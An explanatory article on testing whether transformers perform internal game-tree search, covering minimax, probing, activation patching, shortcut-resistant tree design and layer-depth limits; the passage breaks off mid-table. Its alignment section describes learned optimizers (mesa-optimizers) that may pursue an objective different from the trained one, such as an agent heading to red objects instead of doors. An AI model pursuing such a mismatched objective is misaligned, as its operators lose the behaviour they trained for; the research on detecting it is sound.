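# Tree-structured games as tests of whether transformers search ahead internally

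## What it means for a transformer to search a game tree

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers use tree-structured games, which are small artificial puzzles, to test whether a transformer compares the positions that could follow a move before choosing one. These games work well for this because the experimenter knows every possible future of the game and can change one at a time.

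Two players, Max and Min, play a game that ends on a number. Max wants the number to be high and Min wants it to be low. Max picks A or B, Min replies, and Max makes the last move.

| Max's first move | Min's reply | Endings open to Max |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 9 or 1 |
| A | A2 | 3 or 2 |
| B | B1 | 6 or 0 |
| B | B2 | 5 or 4 |

The right first move is B. A language model that receives this game as text and answers "B" may have applied a rule learned in training, such as "prefer the side with more endings of 4 or above". That rule favours B by three endings to one, but it ignores who moves when. The model may instead have compared possible continuations internally, during the single run of the network that produces the answer. Or it may have written out the comparison, reply by reply, and taken the answer from its own text. A correct choice does not show which process produced it, a problem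 that Sion (2026) calls behavioural underdetermination in *Before the Choice*.

A game tree is the diagram of every sequence of moves from a starting position. It ends in leaves that carry the outcomes, here the eight numbers. One move by one player is a ply, and each ply is one level of the tree, so this game has three. To score the first moves, one works upwards from the leaves. Max, moving last, would take 9 at A1, 3 at A2, 6 at B1 and 5 at B2. Min would therefore answer A with A2 and B with B2, which makes A worth 3 and B worth 5. The number that a position *s* receives in this way is its minimax value:

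$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the outcome} & \text{if } s \text{ is a leaf}\\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if Max moves at } s\\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if Min moves at } s\end{cases}$$

where *s'* runs over the positions one ply further on. Passing values up the tree like this, level by level, is value backup.

Changing the 3 at A2 to a 7 makes A worth 7, so the right opening switches to A, though the counting rule still favours B. Changing the 1 at A1 to an 8 in the original game should not change the answer, because Max would still take the 9. A rule that averaged the endings on each side would get this wrong, since the 8 lifts A's average above B's. A model that responds to the first kind of change and ignores the second has forward dependency, meaning its present choice changes when, and only when, a relevant later branch changes.

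### Inside one forward pass

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and the transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a fixed stack of layers; GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. Each token position has its own running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a channel through which earlier layers pass information to later ones, and which does no processing itself. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities of the next token. One such run from input to output is called a forward pass.

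Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information by reading from the residual stream at some tokens and writing to it at another, with weights that depend on the vectors at those positions. The feed-forward part, a small network usually abbreviated MLP, processes each position separately. In the example game, the 9 and the 3 are at different tokens. For the network to compute that A is worth 3, attention heads have to bring information about both endings to one position, and some component has to keep the smaller value.

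This structure limits the kinds of search a transformer could perform. In the post *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022), then researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, point out that information in a transformer only travels up through the layers, so the number of layers caps the number of consecutive steps behind any one prediction. A layer also cannot take its own output as input, so a network that needs to take the smaller of two values at several depths of a tree has to learn that routine separately in different layers. Generating text loosens the cap, because each new token becomes input to another forward pass.

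Researchers look inside the network with probes. A probe is a small model, often just a linear map, that they train to read a given piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. If a probe on a middle layer gives A's value as 3, then that value, or something that correlates with it, is available there. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that this shows only that the information can be decoded from the layer, not that the layer computes it or that the network uses it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero that may instead be picking up the number of pieces left on the board. With all eight endings in the prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could also solve the task itself, by doing the minimax calculation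 from traces of the raw numbers.

Activation patching tests whether the network depends on the information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite chosen activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Only the landmark differs between the prompts, so if a patch has an effect, the patched activations must carry information about the landmark. In the example game, a natural pair of inputs is the original and the version with a 7 in place of the 3.

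Patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour, while patching from clean to corrupted shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results when a component needs both of its inputs, because corrupting either input breaks the behaviour but restoring only one doesn't repair it. Some networks also have backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, which makes an important component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result applies only to the set of prompts used to obtain it.

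### Look-ahead, search and two kinds of future

Look-ahead means representing later moves and using them to choose the present one. It may follow a single line of play, whereas search compares several. For example, a network could look ahead without searching if it represented "B, then B2, then 5" and favoured B for that reason, without working out where A leads. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They tested for look-ahead along one line and left open whether their chess network compares several. Cruz (2025) has since offered evidence on that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

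Search is implicit if the comparison takes place entirely in the network's activations, and explicit if it takes place in generated text or in an external program that calls the model. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between planning in hidden activations and planning in model outputs. But *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) uses "internal search" for a model that writes a search tree into its own output, which is explicit search by the definition above.

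The word "future" is ambiguous too. In the example game, it refers to the moves Min could make after A and the positions Max would then be in. The prompt already describes all of these, and the model has to work out what they imply for the first move. In other studies, the future consists of tokens the model has yet to write. Sion calls the first kind of future task-relative and the second generation-relative.

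Most research on planning in ordinary language models concerns tokens the model has not yet written, and rhyme is the standard example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku could finish the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Researchers found activations at the end of the first line that represented the coming rhyme word, and suppressing them changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues later produced the same kind of effect with a simpler method in 23 open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a vector to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line, and the second line then tended to end in a different rhyme, with different words leading up to it.

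Information about later tokens can also be present without any planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes features that don't help predict the next token because they will help with later ones. Breadcrumbs are features that help predict the next token and also happen to help with later ones. To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not shape the computation at earlier ones. On one version of an artificial task that rewards pre-caching, an ordinary model reached a loss of 0.016 and a myopic one 0.97, not far from the 1.26 a model would get by always answering zero. On natural language, myopic training made small models such as GPT-2 only slightly worse, but the gap grew with scale and was no longer negligible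 at 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs, because in Google's Gemma 2 pre-cached features contributed less to the prediction of later tokens than features that directly serve the next token.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but nobody would call that planning. The paper therefore requires causal evidence that a model works backwards from a goal to a context that leads up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes planning-compatible representations, which probes detect, from causally active planning sites, which require patching to establish.

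When a model has to write out a whole path through a graph, future tokens and future positions coincide, because the later tokens name the later positions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on a path-finding task carried a comparatively large amount of information about distant tokens before they wrote anything, while models trained on a task based on an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens. A game in which the model outputs only the first move separates future tokens from future positions. The later moves are in the prompt and never appear in the output, so any influence they have on the answer comes from their place in the game.

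### Why alignment researchers ask

Much of the interest comes from a worry about AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network counts as optimization, since the training algorithm searches through possible weights for the network. If the trained network also runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer.

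A learned search process may pursue a different objective from the one that training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, it may navigate competently to the red objects. Getting the learned objective to match the one used in training is the problem of inner alignment, and the paper's concern is a system whose capabilities carry over to new conditions while its objective does not.

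Branching games matter to the argument because they are where training might be expected to produce search at all. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network that learns it has no need to search. Chess positions are far more varied, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network that played chess well would have to learn something like a tree search. They support the intuition with a small model. Suppose an environment has *N* different instances, each of which needs its own policy, and that training has a total of *P* bits of optimization to spend. It can use *f(x)* of them to build a network that does *x* bits of search whenever it runs, and must spread the rest over all the instances. Each instance then benefits from

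$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. One more bit of search at run time raises this total as long as it costs training fewer than *N* bits to build in, so the more varied the environment, the better search pays. Randomly generated game trees make *N* very large on purpose. The model rests on simplifications that its inventors call questionable, and they name a pressure in the other direction: penalising the time a network takes to run favours heuristics that training has worked out in advance. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is under a severe limit of that kind.

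A tree game addresses only part of this worry. It can show whether a network learns to search when searching improves its performance. But the prompt supplies the leaf values, so the game cannot show what a network would search for if nobody gave it an objective. Hubinger and colleagues also say they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that are their main concern.

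### What would count as search

Textbook search algorithms generate candidates, score them and use the scores to refine the set. NicholasKees and janus doubt that a search learned in training would look like this. In their account, search essentially narrows a large space of possibilities to one that meets some criterion, and narrowing 2<sup>N</sup> candidates to one takes *N* bits of optimization, whatever the method. One method is to compress the space. Chess masters remember real positions far better than novices because they store groups of pieces as single units. This advantage disappears on random boards, which suggests that their concepts leave out most of the arrangements that do not occur in play.

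Another way is to work on constraints. A chess player who spots a threat can at once discard every plan that fails to meet it. Similarly, in the example game, once Max knows that B guarantees 5, the 3 at A2 is enough to rule out A without looking at A1. A network that worked in either way might hold no recognisable list of candidate moves. In practice, an experiment on whether a network proposes candidates would test whether it proposes them in a format that, say, a linear probe can read, and a negative result would be evidence only against that narrower claim.

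A definition of search wide enough to cover every case is too broad to guide experiments, because hardly any result could count against it. It would have to include search over actions, over outcomes from which the system works back to actions, and over points in between, such as the bottlenecks of a maze. It would also have to allow any number of options at a time and any method of updating them, as long as a single action comes out at the end. Generating options at random and pruning them would qualify, but so would gradient descent, which adjusts only one candidate, and binary search, which starts with all the candidates and discards half of them at each step. Even a thermostat could be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". Contrasting search with heuristics doesn't solve the problem, because a network of fixed depth can only approximate an open-ended search, and would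 do so with a series of heuristics. Looking for single steps, such as scoring or eliminating an option, is more tractable, though finding one step does not amount to finding a search.

A narrow behavioural test avoids part of this dispute because the experimenter does not have to define search in general. The test checks only whether the model's first move changes when, and only when, a relevant later leaf changes. It does not distinguish between a network that lists every line, one that compresses the tree and one that reasons from constraints. A model fails if it still answers B after the 3 becomes a 7, since by any definition of search it has not taken proper account of that branch. If the model must give its move as the first token of its output, it cannot write out a comparison first.

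The 2019 definition concerns structure, and passing the test is not direct evidence of structure. A model could pass by memorising every tree in the test set, and even when there are too many trees to memorise, some unknown rule might agree with minimax. Internal evidence can address structure more directly, and Sion breaks it into three claims: that the activations contain information about later states, that the network carries out operations that construct or organise that information, and that the information contributes causally to the choice. Careful probing can support the first claim, but a failed probe does not refute it, because the information may be in a form that the probe cannot read. Patching provides evidence about the causal claim. The claim about operations is harder to test. Sion proposes varying how much search a task demands and looking for matching changes inside the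 network, but has not yet run this experiment.

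## Building a game that simple rules cannot solve

Forward dependency, as defined so far, is all or nothing. Trained models rarely behave that cleanly, so an experiment needs a number. The working measure used from here on is not taken from the literature. For each game, the experimenter makes one edit that changes the correct first move and a matched edit that leaves it alone, and records how often the model's own move changes:

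$$D = P(\text{move changes}\mid\text{edit changes the correct move}) - P(\text{move changes}\mid\text{edit does not})$$

A model that follows minimax scores 1, and a model that always answers A scores 0. A model that picks at random also scores 0, since its move changes half the time after either edit. So does a model that switches its move after any edit, because the second term of the subtraction cancels the first.

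Paired edits of this kind come from work on language benchmarks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the makers of a dataset slightly alter items from its test set, changing the right answer but keeping most of the wording. On ten datasets, models did worse on the altered items than on the originals, by up to 25% in some cases. Experts wrote the edits by hand, because a program that can make such edits usually has to be able to do the task already. Edits to game trees can be automated, because a few lines of code can compute the minimax value before and after every possible edit.

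*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) illustrates why exact answers matter. It made two kinds of edit to school mathematics problems that models had solved without writing out any reasoning. One changed a number, which was meant to change the answer, and the other paraphrased the problem, which kept the answer the same. After the number edits, the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time, which suggests that they had memorised some of the problems. But a check with another model found that about 10% of these edits had left the answer unchanged, so 30% is an upper bound. The two edits also differ in kind, since a paraphrase rewrites whole sentences and changes no numbers. The number test counted only whether a model dropped the old answer, which it can do without finding the new one.

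### Why two plies are too few

Suppose Max chooses left or right, Min replies with one of two moves, and the game ends. Each side has two leaves, and a generator draws all four values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Min will take the smaller leaf on whichever side Max picks, so Max should pick the side whose smaller leaf is larger.

Three possible shortcuts are to pick the side with the largest leaf, pick the side with the higher average, or avoid the side with the smallest leaf. If the leaves are *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub> in increasing order, the side that holds *x*<sub>1</sub> is worth only *x*<sub>1</sub>, so the other side is always correct. Avoiding the smallest leaf therefore always agrees with minimax. The success of the other two rules depends on which leaf shares a side with *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the three possibilities are equally likely.

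| Leaf on the same side as *x*<sub>1</sub> | Largest leaf | Higher average |
|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | agrees with minimax | agrees |
| *x*<sub>3</sub> | agrees | agrees |
| *x*<sub>4</sub> | disagrees | agrees half the time |

In the last row, the average favours the correct side if *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> is greater than *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>4</sub>, or in other words if the gap between the two lowest leaves is wider than the gap between the two highest. For uniform draws these gaps have the same distribution, so this happens half the time. The largest-leaf rule therefore agrees with minimax in 2/3 of games, and the higher-average rule in

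$$\frac13+\frac13+\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac56$$

of them. The 2/3 holds for any continuous distribution, but the 5/6 relies on the symmetry of the uniform one. If a few leaves are far larger than the rest, the average mostly follows the largest leaf, and its agreement with minimax falls towards 2/3.

High accuracy on this game is therefore no evidence that a model evaluates the tree. A model that gets 83% of the answers right may be adding up the leaves on each side, and a model that gets them all right may be looking for the smallest of the four leaves and avoiding it. Avoiding the smallest leaf is, in a sense, a correct way to compute minimax here, because the game is too shallow for the tree's structure to affect the answer.

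### A three-ply tree on which the shortcuts fail

Giving Max another move at the end breaks the link between a side's smallest leaf and its value. Take this tree:

| Max's first move | Endings after Min's first option | Endings after Min's second option | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 or 8 | 7 or 2 | 7 |
| Right | 6 or 5 | 9 or 4 | 6 |

On the left-hand branch, Max would finish with 8 after one reply and 7 after the other, so Min chooses the reply that leads to 7. On the right-hand branch, the replies lead to 6 and 9, so Min chooses 6. Minimax therefore picks the left-hand branch. All three shortcuts pick the right-hand branch, because it has the largest leaf and the higher total (24 against 18), and the smallest leaf is on the left.

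Swapping the 1 and the 7 changes the pairs on the left to (7, 8) and (1, 2). Min then chooses the second pair, so the value of the left side drops to 2 and the correct move changes to right. Swapping the 1 and the 2 instead gives (2, 8) and (7, 1), and the left side is still worth 7. Either swap leaves the same four numbers on the left, so their total, maximum and minimum stay the same. Any rule based only on these quantities, alone or in combination, therefore gives the same move before and after either swap.

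| Rule | Original tree | 1 and 7 swapped | 1 and 2 swapped | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | left | right | left | 1 |
| Largest leaf | right | right | right | 0 |
| Higher average | right | right | right | 0 |
| Avoid the smallest leaf | right | right | right | 0 |
| Average each final pair, then let Min choose | right | right | right | 0 |
| Value backup with the last two turns reversed | right | left | right | 1 |

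The bottom row shows a weakness in *D*. A model might work through the tree but give the second ply to Max and the third to Min. It would then value the left side at 2 and the right side at 5, change its answer after one swap and keep it after the other. It would get a perfect *D* even though all its answers were wrong. Its answers depend on the later branches, but in the wrong way, so an experimenter has to report accuracy alongside *D*. Gardner and colleagues propose a stricter score, which gives credit only if a model answers every version of an item correctly. The model that reverses the turns would score zero, and so would the shortcuts, which are right only about the version with the 1 and the 7 swapped.

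The two swaps also differ in size. Both move the 1 and exchange leaves between Min's two replies, but one changes two leaves by 6 and the other changes two leaves by only 1. A model that reacted to any large change would therefore appear to have forward dependency. Swapping the 1 and the 8 controls for this, because it changes the leaves by even more but does not affect the value, since Max chooses between those two leaves. A tougher control is to swap the 5 and the 9 on the right. This lowers the value of the right side from 6 to 5 but does not change the correct move, so a model should keep its answer. Of the twelve possible swaps within a side, only two change the correct move (1 with 7, and 2 with 8), so the other ten can serve as controls.

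In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to competition mathematics. They made two new versions of each of 279 difficult problems, one with a simple edit and one with a hard edit. Both edits were small and changed the answer, but only the simple edit left the original method of solution usable. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, solved 94% of the original problems, 95% of the simple versions and 78% of the hard ones. Some of its errors came from applying the original method where it no longer worked. But the hard versions also required more advanced mathematics, so the drop reflects both reliance on a familiar method and greater difficulty. From a sample of 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation accounted for 40% of o1-mini's mistakes. Leaf swaps largely avoid mixing these two causes, because the tree keeps the same shape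 and the same numbers.

### From one tree to a protocol

A single tree proves little, and randomly generated three-ply trees are kinder to shortcuts than the one above. With independent uniform leaves, the largest-leaf rule still agrees with minimax 2/3 of the time. Max's last move replaces each pair by its larger member, which leaves a two-ply game in which the largest leaf is still present. Avoiding the smallest leaf no longer works every time. It succeeds if the side with the smallest leaf also contains the pair with the lowest maximum. The smallest leaf belongs to that pair with probability

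$$\int_0^1(1-u^2)^3\,du=\frac{16}{35},$$

where *u* is the other leaf in its pair and 1 − *u*<sup>2</sup> is the chance that any other pair has a higher maximum. Failing that, the lowest pair is equally likely to be any of the other three, one of which is on the same side. The rule's total agreement is then 16/35 + (1/3)(19/35) = 67/105, or about 64%. A model that scores 65% on such trees is well above chance and has done no better than a rule that looks at one leaf.

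Items on which the shortcuts and minimax disagree are the informative ones, so they need a separate score. Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013) describe the same difficulty in *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, which reports experiments from the 1980s. They had programs with different backup rules play each other twice on each of 1,600 random boards, with each program starting once. On most boards the starting position decided the winner regardless of the rule, so only boards on which one program won both games could separate the rules. In matches between minimax and a rule that multiplies probabilities, there were 324 to 597 such boards at the search depths where the programs could play differently.

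A test containing only conflict items would create a new shortcut, because the side with the lower average would always be correct. Adding an equal number of items on which all three shortcuts agree with minimax means that each shortcut, and its opposite, scores 50% overall. The two groups still need separate scores, since a model that uses a shortcut on most items and evaluates the tree on a few would get a mediocre total score.

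Correcting for chance is the next step. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, convert accuracy on a choice among *k* options into a skill score:

$$\text{Skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Random guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. Xu and colleagues count a result as evidence of planning only if guessing would produce it less than once in 100,000 tries. With two options and 100 items, that takes at least 72 correct answers. Their task uses path-star graphs, in which several equally long branches leave a start node and the model has to pick the one that ends at a named target. The branches look alike, so a model that doesn't trace them can only guess, although training on whole paths creates another shortcut. They still exclude two-step branches, because the correct first node is then the target's neighbour.

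In a game with leaf values, beating chance is not enough to show that a model searches ahead. On the two-ply game, the higher-average rule would answer about 83% of items correctly, for a skill of 2/3, and would pass the same significance test. With 2,048 items, the size of most test sets in *The Depth Ceiling*, the largest-leaf rule would pass too. The accuracy of the most accurate known shortcut is therefore a better baseline than 1/*k*.

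Node names and listing order can also reveal the answer. Xu and colleagues number the nodes at random and shuffle the list of edges. Suppose a model compares only the first leaf listed on each side of the worked tree. It would choose right (1 against 6), switch to left when 7 is listed first instead of 1, and return to right when 2 is listed first. Its *D* would be 1 even though every answer is wrong. Shuffling the branches, while keeping the same order across the versions of an item, cuts the model's average *D* on this tree to 3/8. If the control is the swap of 1 and 8, which is closer in size, *D* falls to 0.

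To guard against memorisation, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) generates new training examples throughout and discards any that exactly match a test item. Exact matching misses a tree that comes back under different names, however. Minimax depends only on the order of the leaf values, not their size. In the three-ply game there are 8! possible orders of the eight leaves, but exchanging the two branches at any of the seven decision points gives essentially the same game. That leaves

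$$\frac{8!}{2^7}=315$$

different trees, and a training set of a few thousand random games would almost certainly contain them all. A fourth ply raises the number to more than 638 million. An experimenter should therefore hold out whole arrangements, under any names and in any order, as well as individual prompts. Holding out depths is a further test. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained one model on graph problems that needed up to 12 steps of search and tested it on problems that needed up to 20.

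Errors are also useful evidence, because rival rules make different mistakes. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) fits several candidate rules to the moves that language models choose in a board game. The rules all score positions with the same function and differ only in how they back up values. One uses the full tree, another can give deeper positions less weight, and a third ignores the tree and scores each first move directly. The same approach would work for the leaf-value game, with the shortcuts and the reversed-turn rule as candidates. The three shortcuts make the same choice on every version of the worked tree, so the test also needs trees on which their choices differ. On path-star graphs, Xu and colleagues sort wrong answers by their place in the graph. A wrong neighbour of the start node may be a guess, but a node further along the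 correct branch suggests that the model found the branch and failed to trace it all the way back.

### How the generator changes the test

Studies of game-playing algorithms have traditionally drawn every leaf's value independently, as in the calculations above. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025) criticise this practice in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*. In a real game, a strong position tends to lead to many good outcomes, so leaves that share an ancestor tend to have similar values, a pattern that independent draws lack. If leaves can take only finitely many values, independence also makes the value of the starting position settle on a single number as the trees get deeper. Both first moves will then often have the same value, which leaves a look-ahead test item with no single correct answer.

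Their alternative, the forward model, builds the tree from the top down. The generator assigns a value to the starting position and copies it to one randomly chosen successor. It draws the other successors' values from a fixed distribution, cut off so that none is better for the player to move than the inherited value. It repeats this at each level down to the leaves. In win-loss games, adjusting the distribution can produce the full range of difficulty, from easiest to hardest. Boige and colleagues acknowledge that the model is still a simplification, since every position has the same number of moves and the same distribution applies everywhere in the tree.

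Difficulty here means the number of leaves a solving algorithm has to inspect, so a difficult game may still have a shortcut. Under the forward model, with values between 0 and 1 and a uniform distribution at every level, the higher-average rule agrees with minimax about 82% of the time in the two-ply game, compared with 83% when the leaves are independent. Building values level by level does not remove the shortcut, and with some top-down generators the rule always agrees with minimax.

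Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) prove this for one family, prefix value trees, in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. At each position one successor keeps the current value *v*, and every other successor is worse by a fixed amount *k* for the player to move. With two moves per position, the successors average *v* − *k*/2 when Max moves and *v* + *k*/2 when Min moves. Each further ply therefore shifts the average leaf value under both first moves by the same amount. If one first move is better than the other by 1, the average of its leaves is higher by exactly 1 at any depth. A model could choose the best first move in a tree 50 plies deep by adding up the leaves under each move.

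Nguyen and Ramanujan designed critical win-loss games to be harder. Every position in these games is a win for one player or the other. If the player to move has a won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate. If the position is lost, every move loses. As the tree gets deeper, the proportions of winning leaves below good and bad moves get closer together, which can mislead algorithms that average many outcomes. At a critical rate of 1, a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree gradually and averages the results, made worse decisions when it searched longer.

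A model that can count exactly would have less trouble. Suppose each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. A player who is winning on their turn then has one winning move and one losing move, while a player who is losing has two losing moves. If the first player is winning, the subtree under the correct first move has exactly one more position won for that player than the other subtree, and this difference stays the same at every level down to the leaves. Counting the first player's winning leaves under each move therefore gives the right first move every time. A lower critical rate makes the difference vary, but it also produces games in which both first moves win. With any generator, it makes sense to test the obvious shortcuts on its games before training a model.

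Shortcuts that the designer doesn't know about are also a problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an earlier transformer language model, on small logic puzzles that gave some facts and if-then rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. One generator drew the facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. Another assigned the answers first and then drew facts and rules to fit. Both could produce every puzzle in the set, but models trained on puzzles from one generator did badly on puzzles from the other. The table gives accuracy on puzzles that needed six steps of reasoning.

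| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, slightly altered | 55.2% |

If BERT had learned to reason, it would have done well whatever the source of the puzzles. Instead, it had picked up statistical regularities, some of them very simple. For example, the more rules a puzzle contains, the more statements tend to follow from them, so the number of rules alone predicts the answer better than chance. Zhang and colleagues could balance the data to remove most of this effect, but they argue that such regularities are too numerous to remove all at once. Some might also remain after the leaf swaps, though testing on trees from a generator not used in training gives some protection.

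A generator can also produce too few difficult items. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* began with random graphs in which the goal was usually one or two search steps away, and examples that needed more steps were exponentially rarer. The paper's "balanced" generator instead spreads training examples evenly across the number of steps required and builds the graphs so that simple heuristics don't help. The equivalent in the leaf-value game would be to set in advance the proportion of conflict items and the proportion of items at each depth.

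### What a pass leaves open

If a model keeps *D* close to 1 and answers accurately on conflict items, unseen arrangements and trees from a new generator, then its first move depends on the later branches as minimax requires, at least on games like those in the test. Gardner and colleagues note that edited items can reveal errors in where a model draws the boundary between answers but cannot confirm that the boundary is right, because no practical set of edits covers every nearby input.

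Even if a model matched minimax on every possible input, that would not identify the algorithm it uses. In the three-ply game, a model could also find the value of a side by locating its largest leaf, discarding the pair that contains it, and taking the larger leaf of the remaining pair. On the left of the worked tree, this discards (1, 8) and gives 7. On the right, it discards (9, 4) and gives 6. The answer always matches minimax because Min never lets Max reach the pair with the largest leaf. But unlike value backup, this procedure does not compute the value of each of Min's replies and compare them.

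Even when the prompt allows the network to output only its move, the network might use this procedure, back up values level by level, rule out branches early or look up the arrangement in a memorised list of 315. All four methods would give the same response as each other to any leaf swap.

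## How much search fits into a fixed number of layers

Backing up values level by level takes several sequential steps, because Min's best reply depends on what Max would do next. Within a layer, the network processes every token position at the same time, so no position can use a result that another position is computing in that layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many of these steps fit into a forward pass, however hard the game in the prompt is.

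A layer applies the same weights at every position, so one that has learned to take the larger of two numbers can do so for every pair in the prompt at once. But each layer has to learn this operation separately, so training only on three-ply trees creates no pressure to learn it in the extra layer that a fourth ply would need.

### Backing up one level per layer

Take the three-ply tree from the previous section, with the final pairs (1, 8) and (7, 2) on the left and (6, 5) and (9, 4) on the right. Suppose that the prompt has one token for each decision point, such as the bracket that closes its part of the tree. Three layers are then enough for the comparisons:

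| Layer | Comparison | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max takes the larger ending of each pair | 8 and 7 | 6 and 9 |
| 2 | Min takes the smaller of the two results | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | Max compares the two sides | chosen | rejected |

In each layer, two attention heads bring the values of the two successors to the decision point's token, and the feed-forward part combines them:

$$\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad \min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

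ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

A three-ply tree with two moves at every position has seven decision points but needs only three rounds of comparison, because decisions at the same level don't depend on each other. A ten-ply tree has 1,023 decision points and needs ten rounds. Each extra ply doubles the number of endings, and twenty plies give more than a million, so the tree becomes too big for the prompt long before it needs more rounds than a large model has layers. Only long, thin trees, in which most moves end the game at once, can fit more plies into a prompt than a large model has layers.

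The heads also have to find the right tokens to read from, which may take extra layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) contains the closest published result to this construction, a proof that for every depth *d*, some transformer with 2*d* layers can read any threshold circuit of that depth and its inputs from the prompt and compute the output. Each gate in a threshold circuit outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The transformer uses two layers for each level of the circuit and evaluates all the gates at that level in parallel. Games that end only in a win or a loss are a special case, because a position is winning for Max if at least one move leads to a win on Max's turn, or if every move does on Min's turn. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention that splits its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens.

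A wide network can manage with fewer layers. A plan for Max consists of a first move and a response to each possible reply. The three-ply tree allows eight plans, and each leaves Min a choice of two endings. The minimax value is the best result that any plan guarantees:

$$V=\max_{\text{plans}}\ \min_{\text{endings the plan allows}}\ (\text{outcome})$$

In a win-or-lose game, once attention has gathered the endings at one token position, a single feed-forward layer could check every plan. Each plan would have its own unit, which switches on if every ending the plan allows is a win. This takes 8 units for three plies, 128 for five, 32,768 for seven and more than two billion for nine. A shallow network could therefore solve a small game without computing the values of the game positions in between.

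### Doubling the range on a graph

Without an opponent, search can cover far more than one step per layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study transformers that receive a list of a graph's edges and the name of a target node, and then write out a walk one node at a time. They prove that for every *k* ≥ 3 there is a *k*-layer transformer that looks

$$L=1+2^{k-3}$$

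steps ahead before each move. Three layers give a range of 2 steps, six layers give 9 and twenty give 131,073. Ma and Sojoudi also provide their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Before each move, the network checks which unvisited neighbours of the current node lie within *L* − 1 steps of the target and moves to the first one that does. If none does, it follows ordinary depth-first search, which enters any unvisited neighbour and backtracks from dead ends.

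The construction's first layer brings the two ends of each edge together at one token position. The second layer records which nodes each end can reach in one step. Each layer from the third to the second-to-last doubles the number of steps these records cover, and the final layer checks whether the target is in the record of any neighbour of the current node.

Suppose a branch of the graph runs through nodes 0 to 9 in order. The walk is at node 0 and the target is node 9, so a six-layer network has to determine that node 1 leads to node 9.

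| Layer | Stretches joined | Range known from node 1 |
|---|---|---|
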